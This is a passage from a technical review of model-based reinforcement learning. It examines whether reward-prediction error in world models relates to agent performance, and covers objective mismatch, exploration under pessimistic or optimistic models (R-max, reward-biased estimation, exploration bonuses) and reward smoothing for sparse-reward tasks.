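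| Ball in cup | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.75 |

Ten of the 14 correlations between reward error and score are positive. For image error, 13 of the 14 are negative and the other is close to zero. Babaeizadeh and colleagues conclude that final performance correlates strongly with image error but not with reward error.

Many of the individual reward correlations are large, so "no strong correlation" is easy to misread. The absolute values of the 14 reward correlations average 0.61, slightly more than the 0.55 for image error. If each model size supplied one data point, a correlation would need an absolute value above about 0.81 for the image model and 0.67 for the latent model to be significant at the 5% level. Seven of the 14 reward correlations and seven of the 14 image correlations exceed these thresholds. All seven of those image correlations have the same sign, while five of the seven reward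 correlations are positive and two are negative.

The reward correlation can also change sign between models on the same task. On cart-pole balance, it is −0.85 for the image model and 0.93 for the latent model. The corresponding values are 0.94 and −0.84 on the walker, and −0.69 and 0.72 on swing-up. So the tasks do not simply divide into those where accurate reward predictions help and those where they hurt.

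The results also do not show that larger reward errors generally go with higher scores. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least ten of the 14 would have the same sign about 18% of the time. The correlations are not independent either, because both models were tested on the same seven tasks.

Near-equal scores account for only three of the ten positive correlations. The nine latent models averaged 997 on ball in cup with a standard deviation of 3, and 992 on the reacher with a standard deviation of 10. The image models averaged 925 on ball in cup with a standard deviation of 32. Without these three cases, seven of the remaining 11 correlations are still positive, including the 0.94 for the image model on the walker task, where the scores averaged 308 with a standard deviation of 89.

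### Why the online result is hard to interpret

Making a model smaller changes its reward error and its image error together. In the image model, the listed changes affect only the video network, which supplies the images that a separate reward model takes as input. Worse images can therefore raise the reward error and also give the planner less accurate predictions of where its actions lead. In the latent model, the smaller layers also change the latent state. No experiment in the study changed the reward error while leaving the rest of the world model alone, so the correlations cannot isolate the effect of reward error.

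The offline and online experiments also differ in both their models and their training data. In the offline experiment, five different designs learned from the same data, while in the online experiment, different sizes of two designs each learned from their own data. Babaeizadeh and colleagues report no test in which the smaller models all trained on the shared dataset. The change from mostly negative to mostly positive correlations could therefore come from how the agents gathered data, the choice of models, or both.

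In the 2020 paper, the researchers suggest that somewhat inaccurate models may explore better, as one of several possible explanations. In a blog post two months later, *Evaluating Design Trade-offs in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Babaeizadeh and Erhan (2021) wrote that the weak reward correlation is directly related to exploration. The comparison of the two settings is suggestive, but it does not justify this stronger claim.

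The researchers also do not state which data they used to measure the online reward error. Their plot for image error uses each agent's median error during training, which suggests that they measured each agent's error on the data it was gathering at the time. If they measured reward error the same way, the agents' errors come from different test sets.

The scores raise a similar problem. The image model averaged 43 on ball in cup in the main online experiment, but the six sizes of the same model average 925 on that task in the correlation table. The paper describes both as asymptotic performance and does not explain the difference. The correlations may use a high percentile of the scores, as the offline experiment does.

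### Stuck agents have easy rewards to predict

If each agent's reward error does come from its own data, poor agents could have low errors simply because their rewards hardly vary. This is an inference from the study's design that its authors did not test. For example, a cheetah that has fallen on its back and never gets up receives almost no reward at any step, so a model that always predicts zero is nearly always right. A cheetah that runs, stumbles and recovers receives rewards that change from step to step, and its model will probably make larger errors. Comparing the two gives a positive correlation between error and score, even though the larger error did not help the better agent.

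A task with rewards of 0 and 1 shows how strong this effect can be. If an agent receives a reward on a share p of its steps, a model that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of

$$p(1-p).$$

The error is about 0.02 for an agent that succeeds on 2% of its steps, 0.25 for one that succeeds on half of them, and about 0.02 again for one that succeeds on 98%, although the model is equally uninformative in all three cases. The error would therefore rise with the score among weak agents and fall among strong ones.

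The study contains some evidence for this explanation. Its plots of the rewards that agents collected on the cheetah task show that the best agents reached high-reward states that the reward-only agent did not. The image model's correlations also partly fit. Its reward correlation is 0.93 on finger spin and 0.94 on the walker, where average scores were low (185 and 308), and −0.85 on cart-pole balance, where the average was 877. The latent model's correlations do not fit, since they are −0.84 on the walker, where the average score was 489, and 0.93 on cart-pole balance, where it was 647. Stuck agents therefore cannot explain all the positive correlations. They also cannot explain the offline correlation of 0.86 on cart-pole balance, because all five models were tested on the same data.

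Measuring every agent's reward error on one shared set of episodes would remove the problem. Dividing each error by the variance of the agent's own rewards would reduce it, since all three agents in the example would then get a value of 1.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which easier targets lowered the error. When a world model was trained without the term that keeps its latent states spread out, those states collapsed, and the next state became very easy to predict. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, while success fell on every task.

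### Objective mismatch

Ten months before the study appeared, Lambert and colleagues called the wider problem "objective mismatch". A world model learns by reducing its prediction error, but the agent uses it to obtain reward, and lower error does not guarantee more reward. Lambert and colleagues measured accuracy by the likelihood a model gives to recorded data, so the expected correlation with performance is positive.

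For cart-pole, the correlation was 0.59 when Lambert and colleagues measured accuracy on expert episodes, 0.34 on data that agents had gathered, and −0.06 on points spread over the whole state space. For the cheetah, the figures were 0.07, 0.46 and 0.19. The researchers also tested cart-pole models throughout training. With data from the whole state space, some models earned their highest reward far from the point in training where their validation error was lowest.

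They tried to reduce the mismatch by giving more weight to training data near an expert's path. The agents then learned cart-pole from fewer data points, but the method needs a good path in advance, and an agent usually doesn't have one. Training models on the errors that affect value is an older idea. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, cite 2017 work on it by Farahmand and colleagues.

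The models of Lambert and colleagues predicted only motion. Babaeizadeh and colleagues went further by measuring errors in predicted images and predicted rewards side by side. Most later research has continued to study predicted states and observations.

### Tests with newer world models

Several studies from 2026 use LeWorldModel, which learns from images and actions without reward. It compresses each image into a latent state and predicts the next latent state. A planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the latent state of a goal image. Results from this model can show whether accurate predictions lead to good plans, but they include no measure of reward error.

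*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, August 2026) reproduced LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a task in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door. Singh compared three trained models on the same 50 episodes, with goals either 25 or 100 recorded frames ahead, and measured prediction error relative to the error of predicting that nothing moves.

| One-step error | Success, near goals | Success, far goals | Success, far goals with more time |
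|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

More accurate models did better with nearby goals, but the least accurate model did best by a wide margin with distant ones. With the shorter time limit, the two more accurate models tended to overshoot distant goals and ended up farther from them, on average, than an agent that acted at random. The least accurate model also used one past frame as input while the others used three, so accuracy may not be the cause of these differences. Singh tested only these three models, with one random seed each.

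Cheung and He continued to train a released LeWorldModel on PushT, a block-pushing task, for five more passes through the data with three random seeds, saving the model after each pass. The first pass reduced prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four passes, the error fell by another 11%, but success ended at 94.7%. Across the 15 saved models, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Including the starting model changes it to −0.88, so the first pass accounts for nearly all of the apparent relation.

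The flat part of this curve is weak evidence by itself, because error varied by only about 15% among those 15 models, and Cheung and He estimate that their evaluation cannot detect differences in success below roughly four to seven percentage points. Their result on TwoRoom is stronger evidence. Further training cut the prediction error by 93%, but success changed by −0.7 points (uncertainty range −4.2 to 3.1). They also checked whether PushT was too easy to show an improvement. Success from starting positions that were rare in the training data began at 80%, which left room to improve, but it also stopped rising after the first pass.

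### Which part of the error affects the choice

An error that all candidate plans share can leave their ranking unchanged. Min and colleagues tested this on four families of world model and four tasks. For each starting state, they took 300 action sequences and split the prediction error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that varied between them. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the varying part led to better choices than correcting the common part, even though it left more total error.

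Two of the six combinations involve DreamerV3, but the test concerned its latent states, not its reward model. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, correcting the common part helped more on two tasks, so which part matters depends on the setting.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, used a grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers that describe the state matter for this task, such as the positions of the agent and the key. The other six describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random. The researchers added noise to the predictions for each group separately. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total prediction error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers. With two models whose total errors differed by about 1%, the agent succeeded in 97% and 37% of episodes.

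This experiment gives stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of ready-made models, because Wang and colleagues chose the errors. But the planner received the true reward function and the true state values, so the experiment tests only errors in predicted states. It also relies on knowing in advance which parts of the state matter.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (June 2026) describes how to extract a world model from an agent's value estimates. Its experiments used networks of 42 sizes, with ten seeds each, on a reacher task. As expected, agents with higher returns yielded models with lower ordinary prediction error for the arm's motion, both during training and at the end. The agents did not plan with these models, so the result shows that good agents can contain accurate information about the world, but not that a more accurate model makes a planner better.

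### Language agents that predict observations

Researchers have asked the same question about agents built on language models, which act by writing commands and receive text or web pages in return. For every model tested, *Dyna-Think* (2025) reports a correlation of at least 0.32 between how accurately an agent predicted the results of its actions on a task and how often it completed that task. Some tasks may be easier both to predict and to complete, which would produce a correlation even if accurate prediction did not help agents complete them.

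Che, Yan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026) by changing what the agents learned to predict. The paper audits training methods that reward a language model for predicting the next observation. Some agents trained on the true next observation. Others trained on a real observation from an unrelated step, which looked plausible but was wrong. Another group received random rewards unrelated to the environment.

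The results for ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks, were as follows when the agents could see a list of allowed actions:

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% |

Training on wrong observations halved prediction accuracy but kept most of the improvement in success. Across three settings, covering two environments and two training methods, it lowered accuracy by 15 to 62 percentage points and success by less than 3 points. One of the three is weak evidence, because no agent in that environment succeeded on more than 2% of single attempts. When the ALFWorld agents had no list of allowed actions, those trained on wrong observations succeeded more often than those trained on true ones (14.5% against 9.0%).

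Che and colleagues found that all the trained agents weighed more alternatives before acting and, in ALFWorld, got stuck repeating actions far less often. These changes could raise success even if prediction did not improve. The audit covers predicted observations rather than predicted rewards, and its agents did not use a separate planner to search through predicted outcomes. Wrong predictions could hurt performance more in an agent that uses one.

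### The few later tests of reward accuracy

There appears to be no direct replication of the 2020 reward correlations with DreamerV3 or any other current agent. The available robotics benchmarks offer little help. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 160 of them, of which 113 score how well a robot or agent completes its task, 43 score the quality of predictions, and only four turn predictions into actions and score the outcome.

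Two indirect tests do concern rewards, and both found the expected link between more accurate reward predictions and better performance. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared agents that learned to process images from scratch with agents that used ready-made image features. The agents that learned from scratch usually performed better, and errors in their predicted rewards built up less. Their world models were also more accurate in general, so the better reward predictions may not explain their better performance.

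*Agent-RewardBench* (2025) reports a much stronger correlation, 0.981 (p = 0.003), between five reward models' accuracy on its benchmark and success on web tasks. Each reward model in turn guided a search through the tasks, while the same language model proposed the actions. All five were scored on the same benchmark, so the correlation cannot be explained by some models having easier rewards to predict. But they ranged from GPT-4o to much smaller open models, and may have differed in other abilities that affect the search. The reward models were also already trained and did not learn from the pages that the search visited, so the test leaves out the feedback loop of online learning.

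## Exploration when the model is pessimistic about unseen states

An online agent's choices determine its training data, so its reward model can predict every recorded reward correctly and still keep the agent away from better rewards it has never recorded. Babaeizadeh and colleagues suggested this as one possible reason some of their agents scored higher when reward error was larger. A model that overfits the observed states and is pessimistic about all others can lead the planner back to familiar states, while a less accurate model might lead it to new ones.

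### How an agent gets stuck

The proposed process works as follows:

1. The agent records states with modest rewards, and the reward model fits them closely.
2. The model has no data on other states, and its predictions there happen to be lower.
3. The planner picks the actions with the highest predicted return, which lead back to the familiar states.
4. The new episodes contain rewards that the model already predicts well, so training on them hardly changes it. Its measured error stays low.
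5. The planner makes the same choices again, and the policy settles into a poor routine.

The process depends on the pessimism in step 2, but a neural network is not necessarily pessimistic about unfamiliar states. If it predicts too high a reward for them, the agent soon visits them and corrects the predictions. Whether a prediction is pessimistic also depends on the task. Predicting zero reward for every unfamiliar state is pessimistic in the DeepMind Control Suite, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, but optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1.

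Bad luck can have the same effect in states the agent has already visited. Noise in the recorded rewards and transitions can make a good state look poor, so the agent avoids it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes a classic case in which an agent tries each option once and then always picks the one with the highest average. If one option pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.5, there is a 10% chance that the better option pays nothing on its only trial while the worse one pays 1. The agent then never tries the better option again, because the worse one's average can never fall to zero.

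Adding random noise to the actions, as PlaNet does, may not free a stuck agent. In the corridor task, the goal lies ten steps from the room. Suppose noise moves the agent towards the goal on 5% of its steps, and the planner turns it back on the rest. The chance that noise moves it towards the goal ten times in a row is about one in ten trillion.

### An example with two options

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices between two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5 and option B always gives 0.8. The agent is not given these values, and it tries A first.

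One reward model stores the exact reward of any option the agent has tried and predicts zero for any option it has not. After the agent first chooses A, the model predicts 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the agent keeps choosing A. The model's error on the data the agent collects is zero throughout, but the agent earns 500 when it could have earned 800.

Another model starts by predicting a reward of 1 for both options. Each time the agent tries an option, the model moves its prediction for that option halfway to the actual reward. After the agent tries A, the model predicts 0.75 for A, which is 0.25 too high, but still predicts 1 for B. The agent therefore tries B, and the prediction for B falls to 0.9 and then gradually towards 0.8. Because it never drops below 0.75, the agent stays with B and earns 799.7. The model never corrects its error on A, but this does not reduce the agent's reward.

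Optimism reduces the agent's reward if B is the worse option. Suppose B gives a reward of only 0.2. When the optimistic agent tries B, the prediction for B falls to 0.6, below the 0.75 for A. The agent goes back to A until the prediction for A drops to 0.5625, then tries B once more. The prediction for B falls to 0.4 and stays below the one for A from then on. In each of the two trials of B, the agent receives 0.3 less than it would have from A.

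| Model | Total reward if B pays 0.8 | Total reward if B pays 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact on its data, pessimistic about B | 500 | 500 |
| Inexact, optimistic about B | 799.7 | 499.4 |
| Best possible | 800 | 500 |

The optimistic agent loses little reward because there is only one untried option and trying it does no lasting harm. With 100 untried options that each give a reward of 0.2, it would try every one twice and lose 60. If choosing B ended all further rewards, the agent would collect 0.5 instead of 500.

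### What the 2020 study says about this explanation

Babaeizadeh and colleagues call their idea speculation and add that their results do not necessarily imply that less accurate models explore better. Their main evidence is that some models changed rank when they trained on shared data instead of gathering their own. The table gives the scores of all five models on two tasks. The image hybrid predicts the next image but estimates the reward from the network's internal state. The latent hybrid predicts the next latent state but estimates the reward from a predicted image.

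| Model | Walker, online | Walker, offline | Cheetah, online | Cheetah, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 373 | 568 | 447 | 503 |
| Image hybrid | 251 | 731 | 240 | 490 |
| Latent model | 645 | 552 | 426 | 502 |
| Latent hybrid | 541 | 383 | 233 | 282 |
| Reward-only model | 156 | 300 | 102 | 217 |

The online scores are averages over three runs, while the offline scores are 90th percentiles, so the ranking of models within each column is more informative than the difference in scores between columns. On the walker task, the image hybrid ranked fourth when it gathered its own data but first when all the models used the same data, while the latent model dropped from first to third. This suggests that a model can be good for planning without being good at gathering data.

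However, the shared dataset was five times as large as what a single agent gathers online, so the image hybrid may just need more data. Both models that predict latent states also ranked higher online than offline on the walker, so the difference may come from how the models predict transitions rather than from their optimism about rewards.

Such reversals were also less common than Babaeizadeh and colleagues suggest when they write that the best models offline are often not the best online. The same model came first in both settings on five of the seven tasks. The rank correlation between online and offline scores, which is 1 when the order of the five models is the same, was 0.1 on the walker task and at least 0.7 on each of the other six.

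Babaeizadeh and colleagues also tested optimism more directly on the cheetah task. They trained the models only on states with low rewards, then compared predicted with actual rewards on episodes that included high ones. The image model and the latent model were pessimistic and rarely predicted more than the actual reward. The latent hybrid was optimistic and extrapolated well to the high rewards, but it did poorly offline. They suggest that it was too optimistic.

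The online scores are a better test of whether optimism helps exploration, and they do not show that it does either. The two pessimistic models had the highest online scores on the cheetah, 447 and 426, while the optimistic one scored 233. This is only one task, however, and pessimism may do little harm there. The cheetah earns more reward for running slightly faster, so an agent can improve gradually without ever predicting a high reward in an unfamiliar state. A task with sparse rewards would be a more informative test.

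A larger experiment supports the related claim that online agents correct their own overestimates. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, trained DreamerV3 agents online on 31 tasks, then trained new agents, with different starting weights, on the data those agents had gathered. The new agents usually did worse and had larger world-model errors in the states they visited. In a maze task, only the online agent reached the goal. The typical place on its path appeared 650 times in the training data, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for typical places on the paths of two offline agents.

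Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that the offline agents could not correct their models in this way. Their error measure combines rewards, images and transitions, so it does not show how much of the problem came from rewards. They also found that adding exploration data helped the offline agents. This may explain why offline training worked well in the 2020 study, where the dataset combined the experience of five different agents.

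### Why a stuck agent's model is too pessimistic

Control theorists analysed this problem decades before deep learning. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes the early results. In that early work, the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. At each step, it picks the model that makes its recorded data most likely and follows the best policy for that model.

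Mandl showed in 1974 that this works if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state, because any action then provides evidence about which model is true. Most problems do not meet this condition. For example, pulling one lever on a slot machine gives no information about the others. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that, without the condition, the agent can settle on a model that is correct only about the actions it keeps taking.

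In 1982, Kumar and Becker noticed that the remaining error has a definite direction. Let θ be the model on which the agent settles, $\pi_\theta$ the best policy in that model, and p the real environment. Write J for the average reward of a policy and J* for the highest average reward that any policy can achieve. Then

$$J^*(\theta) = J(\theta,\pi_\theta) = J(p,\pi_\theta) \le J^*(p).$$

The first equality holds because the agent follows the policy that is best in its model. The second holds because the model is correct about the actions this policy takes. The inequality holds because no policy can do better than the best one in the real environment. The final model can therefore underestimate the best available reward but never overestimate it. An overestimate would lead the agent to test it and find the error. In the two-option example, the stuck agent's model predicts that it can earn at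 most 0.5 per choice, when it could earn 0.8.

Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly when an agent that never explores on purpose can get stuck on the wrong option. Suppose the agent knows a set of possible reward functions, one of which is true. A decoy is a false function in the set that correctly predicts the reward of its own best option, even though another option is actually better. If there is a decoy, the agent has some chance of choosing the wrong option forever, because the rewards it receives match the decoy's predictions. If there is none, its average loss per choice shrinks to zero. The result assumes a finite set of functions, and the chance of getting stuck can be very small. Slivkins and colleagues also extend the result to episodic reinforcement learning.

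An agent can use known relationships between rewards to rule out a decoy. If the rewards of the two options in the example are known to total 1.3, trying A also reveals that B's reward is 0.8. A neural reward model similarly generalises from visited to unvisited states, so an agent using one can avoid getting stuck if the observed rewards contain enough information about the others.

Radji and Maillard (2025), in *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?*, searched for decoys of this kind in a neural world model of a small maze. They altered the model as little as possible along the best route until a worse policy looked better. The altered model let the agent pass through a wall, but its predictions elsewhere barely changed. The search took 165 rounds for a lightly trained model and 1,506 for one with five times as much training. This suggests that more training makes a misleading alternative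 harder to find, although Radji and Maillard tested only one maze and changed only its transitions.

### Ways to add optimism on purpose

Kumar and Becker's solution was to bias the choice of model in the opposite direction. Their method, reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation, can take the form of choosing the model θ that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\,J^*(\theta) + \sum_{s<t}\log P_\theta(\text{step } s),$$

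where t is the current step and $P_\theta(\text{step } s)$ is the probability that the model gives to what happened at step s. The weight α(t) has to grow without limit, but more slowly than t. If it stops growing, the agent may stop testing promising alternatives, and if it grows too fast, the bias can outweigh the data. Kumar and Becker proved that with a suitable weight, the agent's long-run average reward is the highest possible.

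Suppose, for example, that options A and B each pay either 0 or 1. In two candidate models, A pays 1 half the time, but B pays 1 with probability 0.2 in the first model and 0.8 in the second. Data from A fit both models equally well, so the bias leads the agent to choose the second model and try B. If the true probability is 0.2, each trial of B lowers the second model's log-likelihood relative to the first's by about 0.83 on average. With α(t) = ln t, the bias towards the second model is 0.3 ln t, or about 2.1 after 1,000 choices and 4.1 after a million. About three trials of B are therefore enough to reject the second model after 1,000 choices, and about five after a million.

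Researchers measure the effect of such mistakes by regret, the total reward lost compared with following the best policy from the start. An agent that gets stuck loses the same amount at every step, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Mete, Singh and colleagues proved that regret under their version of reward-biased estimation grows only logarithmically with time. Their proof assumes that the agent knows which transitions are impossible and has a lower bound on the probability of each of the others.

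*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) introduced a simpler rule. At the start, the agent's model assigns the highest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, to every action in every state. It also predicts that each action leads to an imaginary state where the agent receives this reward forever. The agent replaces the assumed reward with the observed one the first time it tries an action in a state, but keeps the assumed transition until it has tried the action there often enough to estimate where it leads. The agent always follows the best plan in its current model.

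The plan either earns close to the best possible reward or is likely to take the agent to something it has not yet learned. The agent has a limited amount to learn, so the second case can happen only a limited number of times. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the agent reaches nearly the best average reward, with high probability, after a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem. But with 10 states, plans of 10 steps, rewards of at most 1 and an error setting of 0.1, their formula requires more than 64 billion trials of each action in each state before the agent treats that combination as known.

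An exploration bonus is a more gradual form of optimism. The agent adds something to the predicted reward wherever it has little data, and the bonus shrinks as data accumulate. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, plan with the reward

$$r(x,u) + \lambda_n\,\lVert\sigma_n(x,u)\rVert,$$

where x is the state, u the action, $\sigma_n$ the model's uncertainty about the next state after n episodes, and $\lambda_n$ the weight of the bonus. They prove that, for sufficiently smooth dynamics and a suitable weight, the planned return of every policy is at least its true return with high probability. For many common kinds of dynamics, the average loss per episode then shrinks to zero. In practice, they tune the weight rather than use the value from the proof.

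A bonus can also send the agent to places where it has nothing useful to learn. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests such bonuses in a grid where some cells behave predictably and others at random. A bonus equal to the prediction error failed completely, because the error in the random cells stays high however often the agent visits them. A bonus based on the number of visits made the agent explore more widely, but even late in training the agent spent only 58.7% of its time in the predictable region, where the model could improve.

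Randomly changing the recorded rewards can encourage exploration without any estimate of uncertainty. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* describes a family of methods that add noise to the collected data and then plan as if the noisy data were correct. These methods have strong theoretical guarantees and often do better in practice than methods with a fixed bonus.

The noise has the greatest effect where data are scarce, because it averages out over many records. Suppose the agent has 100 records of option A averaging 0.5, and one unlucky record of option B at 0.2. If it adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every record, B has the higher noisy average about 28% of the time, so the agent soon tries B again. If B still averages 0.2 after 100 records, it has the higher noisy average only about once in 90,000 draws. An option with no records receives no noise,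 so the agent needs a starting guess for it.

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, add zero-mean noise to each reward and gradually reduce it during training. They prove, for two standard learning algorithms, that the noise makes the agent's paths more varied. This result is weaker than those for R-max and reward-biased estimation, because more varied paths do not guarantee that the agent finds the best policy. The method improved two model-free agents on several simulated robot tasks, but Ma and colleagues did not test it in agents that learn a reward model.

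### Why a badly fitted model is different

These methods introduce errors that raise predicted returns, mostly where the agent has little data, and the errors fade as it learns more. Noise in the rewards can also lower predictions, but the agent redraws the noise repeatedly, so an option that looks poor in one draw may look good in the next. A reward model whose network is too small to fit well has none of these safeguards. It may underestimate the reward in states the agent should visit, and more data may not correct it. It can also make errors in familiar states, which lead to poor choices without helping exploration.

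This makes optimism a weak explanation for the positive correlations in the 2020 study. Making a network smaller raises its error but does not reliably make it optimistic. Useful optimism also doesn't have to increase the error on recorded data. With fixed rewards, R-max predicts every recorded reward exactly and is wrong only about the rewards for actions the agent has never tried. A test on the agent's own data would show these errors only if it compared predictions with new rewards before the model had learned from them. A large error on recorded data could equally come from optimism, pessimism or poor fit.

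### Experiments with optimistic agents

Sukhija and colleagues added their bonus to Dreamer and tested it on tasks with camera images. It scored about the same as ordinary Dreamer on most tasks, but did better on finger spin and on Venture, an Atari game with sparse rewards where ordinary Dreamer scored nothing.

The researchers then subtracted a penalty for large actions from the reward in a cart-pole task and in finger spin. Ordinary Dreamer failed to solve either task, while the agent with the bonus scored much higher. An agent can easily get stuck in such tasks because large actions are penalized immediately but earn no reward until the agent has learned to use them well. Earlier work had found that agents without a bonus settled on small actions under such penalties.

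A test with a remote-controlled car gave a similar result. The car had to drift into a parking position, and received little reward until it came close to succeeding. Without the bonus, the agent succeeded in one of five attempts and learned to stay where it started in the other four. With the bonus, it learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. These results show that seeking uncertain states can free a stuck agent, but they don't establish that a pessimistic reward model caused the problem, because the bonus depends on uncertainty about the next state and the researchers did not measure reward errors.

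*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) applied reward-biased estimation to DreamerV3. During training, the method makes imagined transitions slightly more likely if they lead to higher returns than expected. It changes the transition model rather than the reward model. On 26 Atari games with limited training data, the average score rose from 97% to 153%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance.

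Two games, Up N Down and Krull, account for about 54 of the 55 percentage points of this improvement. In Krull, the average score doubled but the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few very successful runs must have raised the average. The optimistic agent's average score was higher in 14 of the 26 games, lower in 11 and the same in one.

The results on sparse rewards are more relevant to exploration, but mixed. The method improved performance on the sparse versions of cart-pole swing-up and a similar task, acrobot swing-up. In Private Eye, an Atari game with sparse rewards, the average score rose from 894 to 1,676, but the median stayed at 100. Both agents scored zero in Freeway.

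Performance depended heavily on the amount of optimism. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001 throughout, and a weight of 0.1 performed poorly on sparse cart-pole. A constant weight also does not meet the conditions of the original proof, which requires the bias's influence to fade relative to the data. The researchers acknowledge that a better schedule for the weight could improve exploration.

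In *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026), the agent imagines several action sequences from the same state and adds a bonus if their predicted returns differ widely. The bonus gradually fades to nothing after the agent first finds a reward in training. The agent also runs a planner while gathering data, and accepts the planner's suggestions only if they look clearly better than what the policy would do.

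On three difficult robot manipulation tasks, the full method succeeded in 53% of test episodes on average. The basic agent succeeded in 8%, and adding a permanent bonus did not help, with success in 6%. The comparison does not include a fading bonus without the planner, so it does not show how much the bonus contributed to the full method. A version that accepted every suggestion from the planner reached 32%, which suggests that planning accounted for much of the improvement.

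Tran and Yu also tested Plan2Explore, an agent that seeks states where its predictions of the next observation disagree. On a task where a robot hand has to open a door, Plan2Explore succeeded 85% of the time, while DreamerV3 never did. On a set of ten other manipulation tasks, Plan2Explore succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 24% for DreamerV3.

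## When poor reward prediction is the bottleneck

An agent can explore well, find a reward and still fail to pursue it because its reward model does not learn to predict that reward. Lee and colleagues found this problem in DreamerV3 on several sparse-reward tasks, and making the rewards easier to predict raised its scores on most of them. Their results, together with experiments that gave the reward more weight in training, are the strongest evidence that reward error can limit an agent's performance.

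### Why a model can ignore a rare reward

Suppose a robot pushes a block towards a bin and receives a reward of 1 on the step when the block first touches the bin. The camera images just before and just after contact look almost the same, so the reward model cannot predict exactly which step brings the reward.

If the model always predicts zero, it is wrong by 1 at a single step, and its squared error over the episode is 1. If it predicts the reward one step early, it is wrong by 1 at two steps, and its squared error is 2. Predicting the reward one step early therefore produces twice as much squared error as leaving it out. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why reward models omit sparse rewards.

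The model could also spread its prediction over several steps. If the reward is equally likely to arrive at any of k steps, predicting 1/k at each of them gives the lowest expected error:

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^2 + (k-1)\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^2 = 1-\frac{1}{k}.$$

| Prediction | Expected error, 2 possible steps | 5 possible steps | 10 possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
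| The full reward at one of the steps | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| An equal share at each step | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Zero is therefore never the best prediction under squared error. The equal shares also add up to the full reward, so a planner that sums them would do almost as well as with exact predictions. But with ten possible steps, learning to spread the prediction lowers the total error only from 1 to 0.9. Because fitting the rare reward reduces the error so little, the model may fit other things first.

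Other ways of measuring the error make the problem worse. Under absolute error, predicting q at each of the k steps gives an expected total error of 1 + (k − 2)q, so zero is the best prediction when there are more than two possible steps. A logarithmic scale makes the model underpredict large rewards. One of the tasks that Lee and colleagues used gives a reward of 300 for completing each stage, which becomes ln 301, or about 5.7. If this is spread over ten steps, predicting 0.57 at each step minimises the squared error on the logarithmic scale. But 0.57 converts back to a reward of only 0.77, so the ten predictions add up to 7.7 instead of 300.

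DreamerV3 divides the range of rewards into bins and predicts a probability for each bin. Lee and colleagues compared this method with squared and absolute error, both on a logarithmic scale. Reward prediction remained difficult with all three, and absolute error led to much worse performance. The choice of loss therefore affects performance, but it does not fully explain why DreamerV3 misses rewards.

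### Spreading rewards over neighbouring steps

Lee and colleagues compared DreamerV3's predicted rewards with the real ones on four tasks and found that the model missed many of the sparse rewards. The agents' failures matched the missed rewards. In RoboDesk, a robot arm must put a block in a bin, push another block off the table and press a button, in that order. The reward model did not reliably detect the completion of the second stage, and the agent never got past the first. In Earthmoving, where a wheel loader carries rocks to a truck, the model missed the rewards for successful dumping, and the agent often dropped the rocks outside the truck.

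The remedy, DreamSmooth, changes the rewards before the agent stores them. It replaces each reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it,

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1,$$

where L is the number of steps that it looks in each direction and the f are the weights. The reward model trains only on these smoothed rewards.

With equal weights over nine steps, a reward of 1 becomes nine rewards of 1/9. Predicting zero throughout now gives a total squared error of 9 × (1/9)², or 0.111. Predicting all nine rewards one step late makes only two predictions wrong, each by 1/9, for a total of 0.025. Even predicting them four steps late gives 0.099, which is still lower than the error from predicting zero.

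Smoothing clearly improved DreamerV3's scores on RoboDesk, on Earthmoving and on Hand, in which a robot hand turns a block to a series of orientations. The reward models also predicted most of the smoothed rewards. On seven DeepMind Control tasks and six Atari games, where the rewards were easier to predict, smoothing made little difference. Each sparse-reward comparison used only three runs, but the pattern is consistent with missed rewards having limited the agents.

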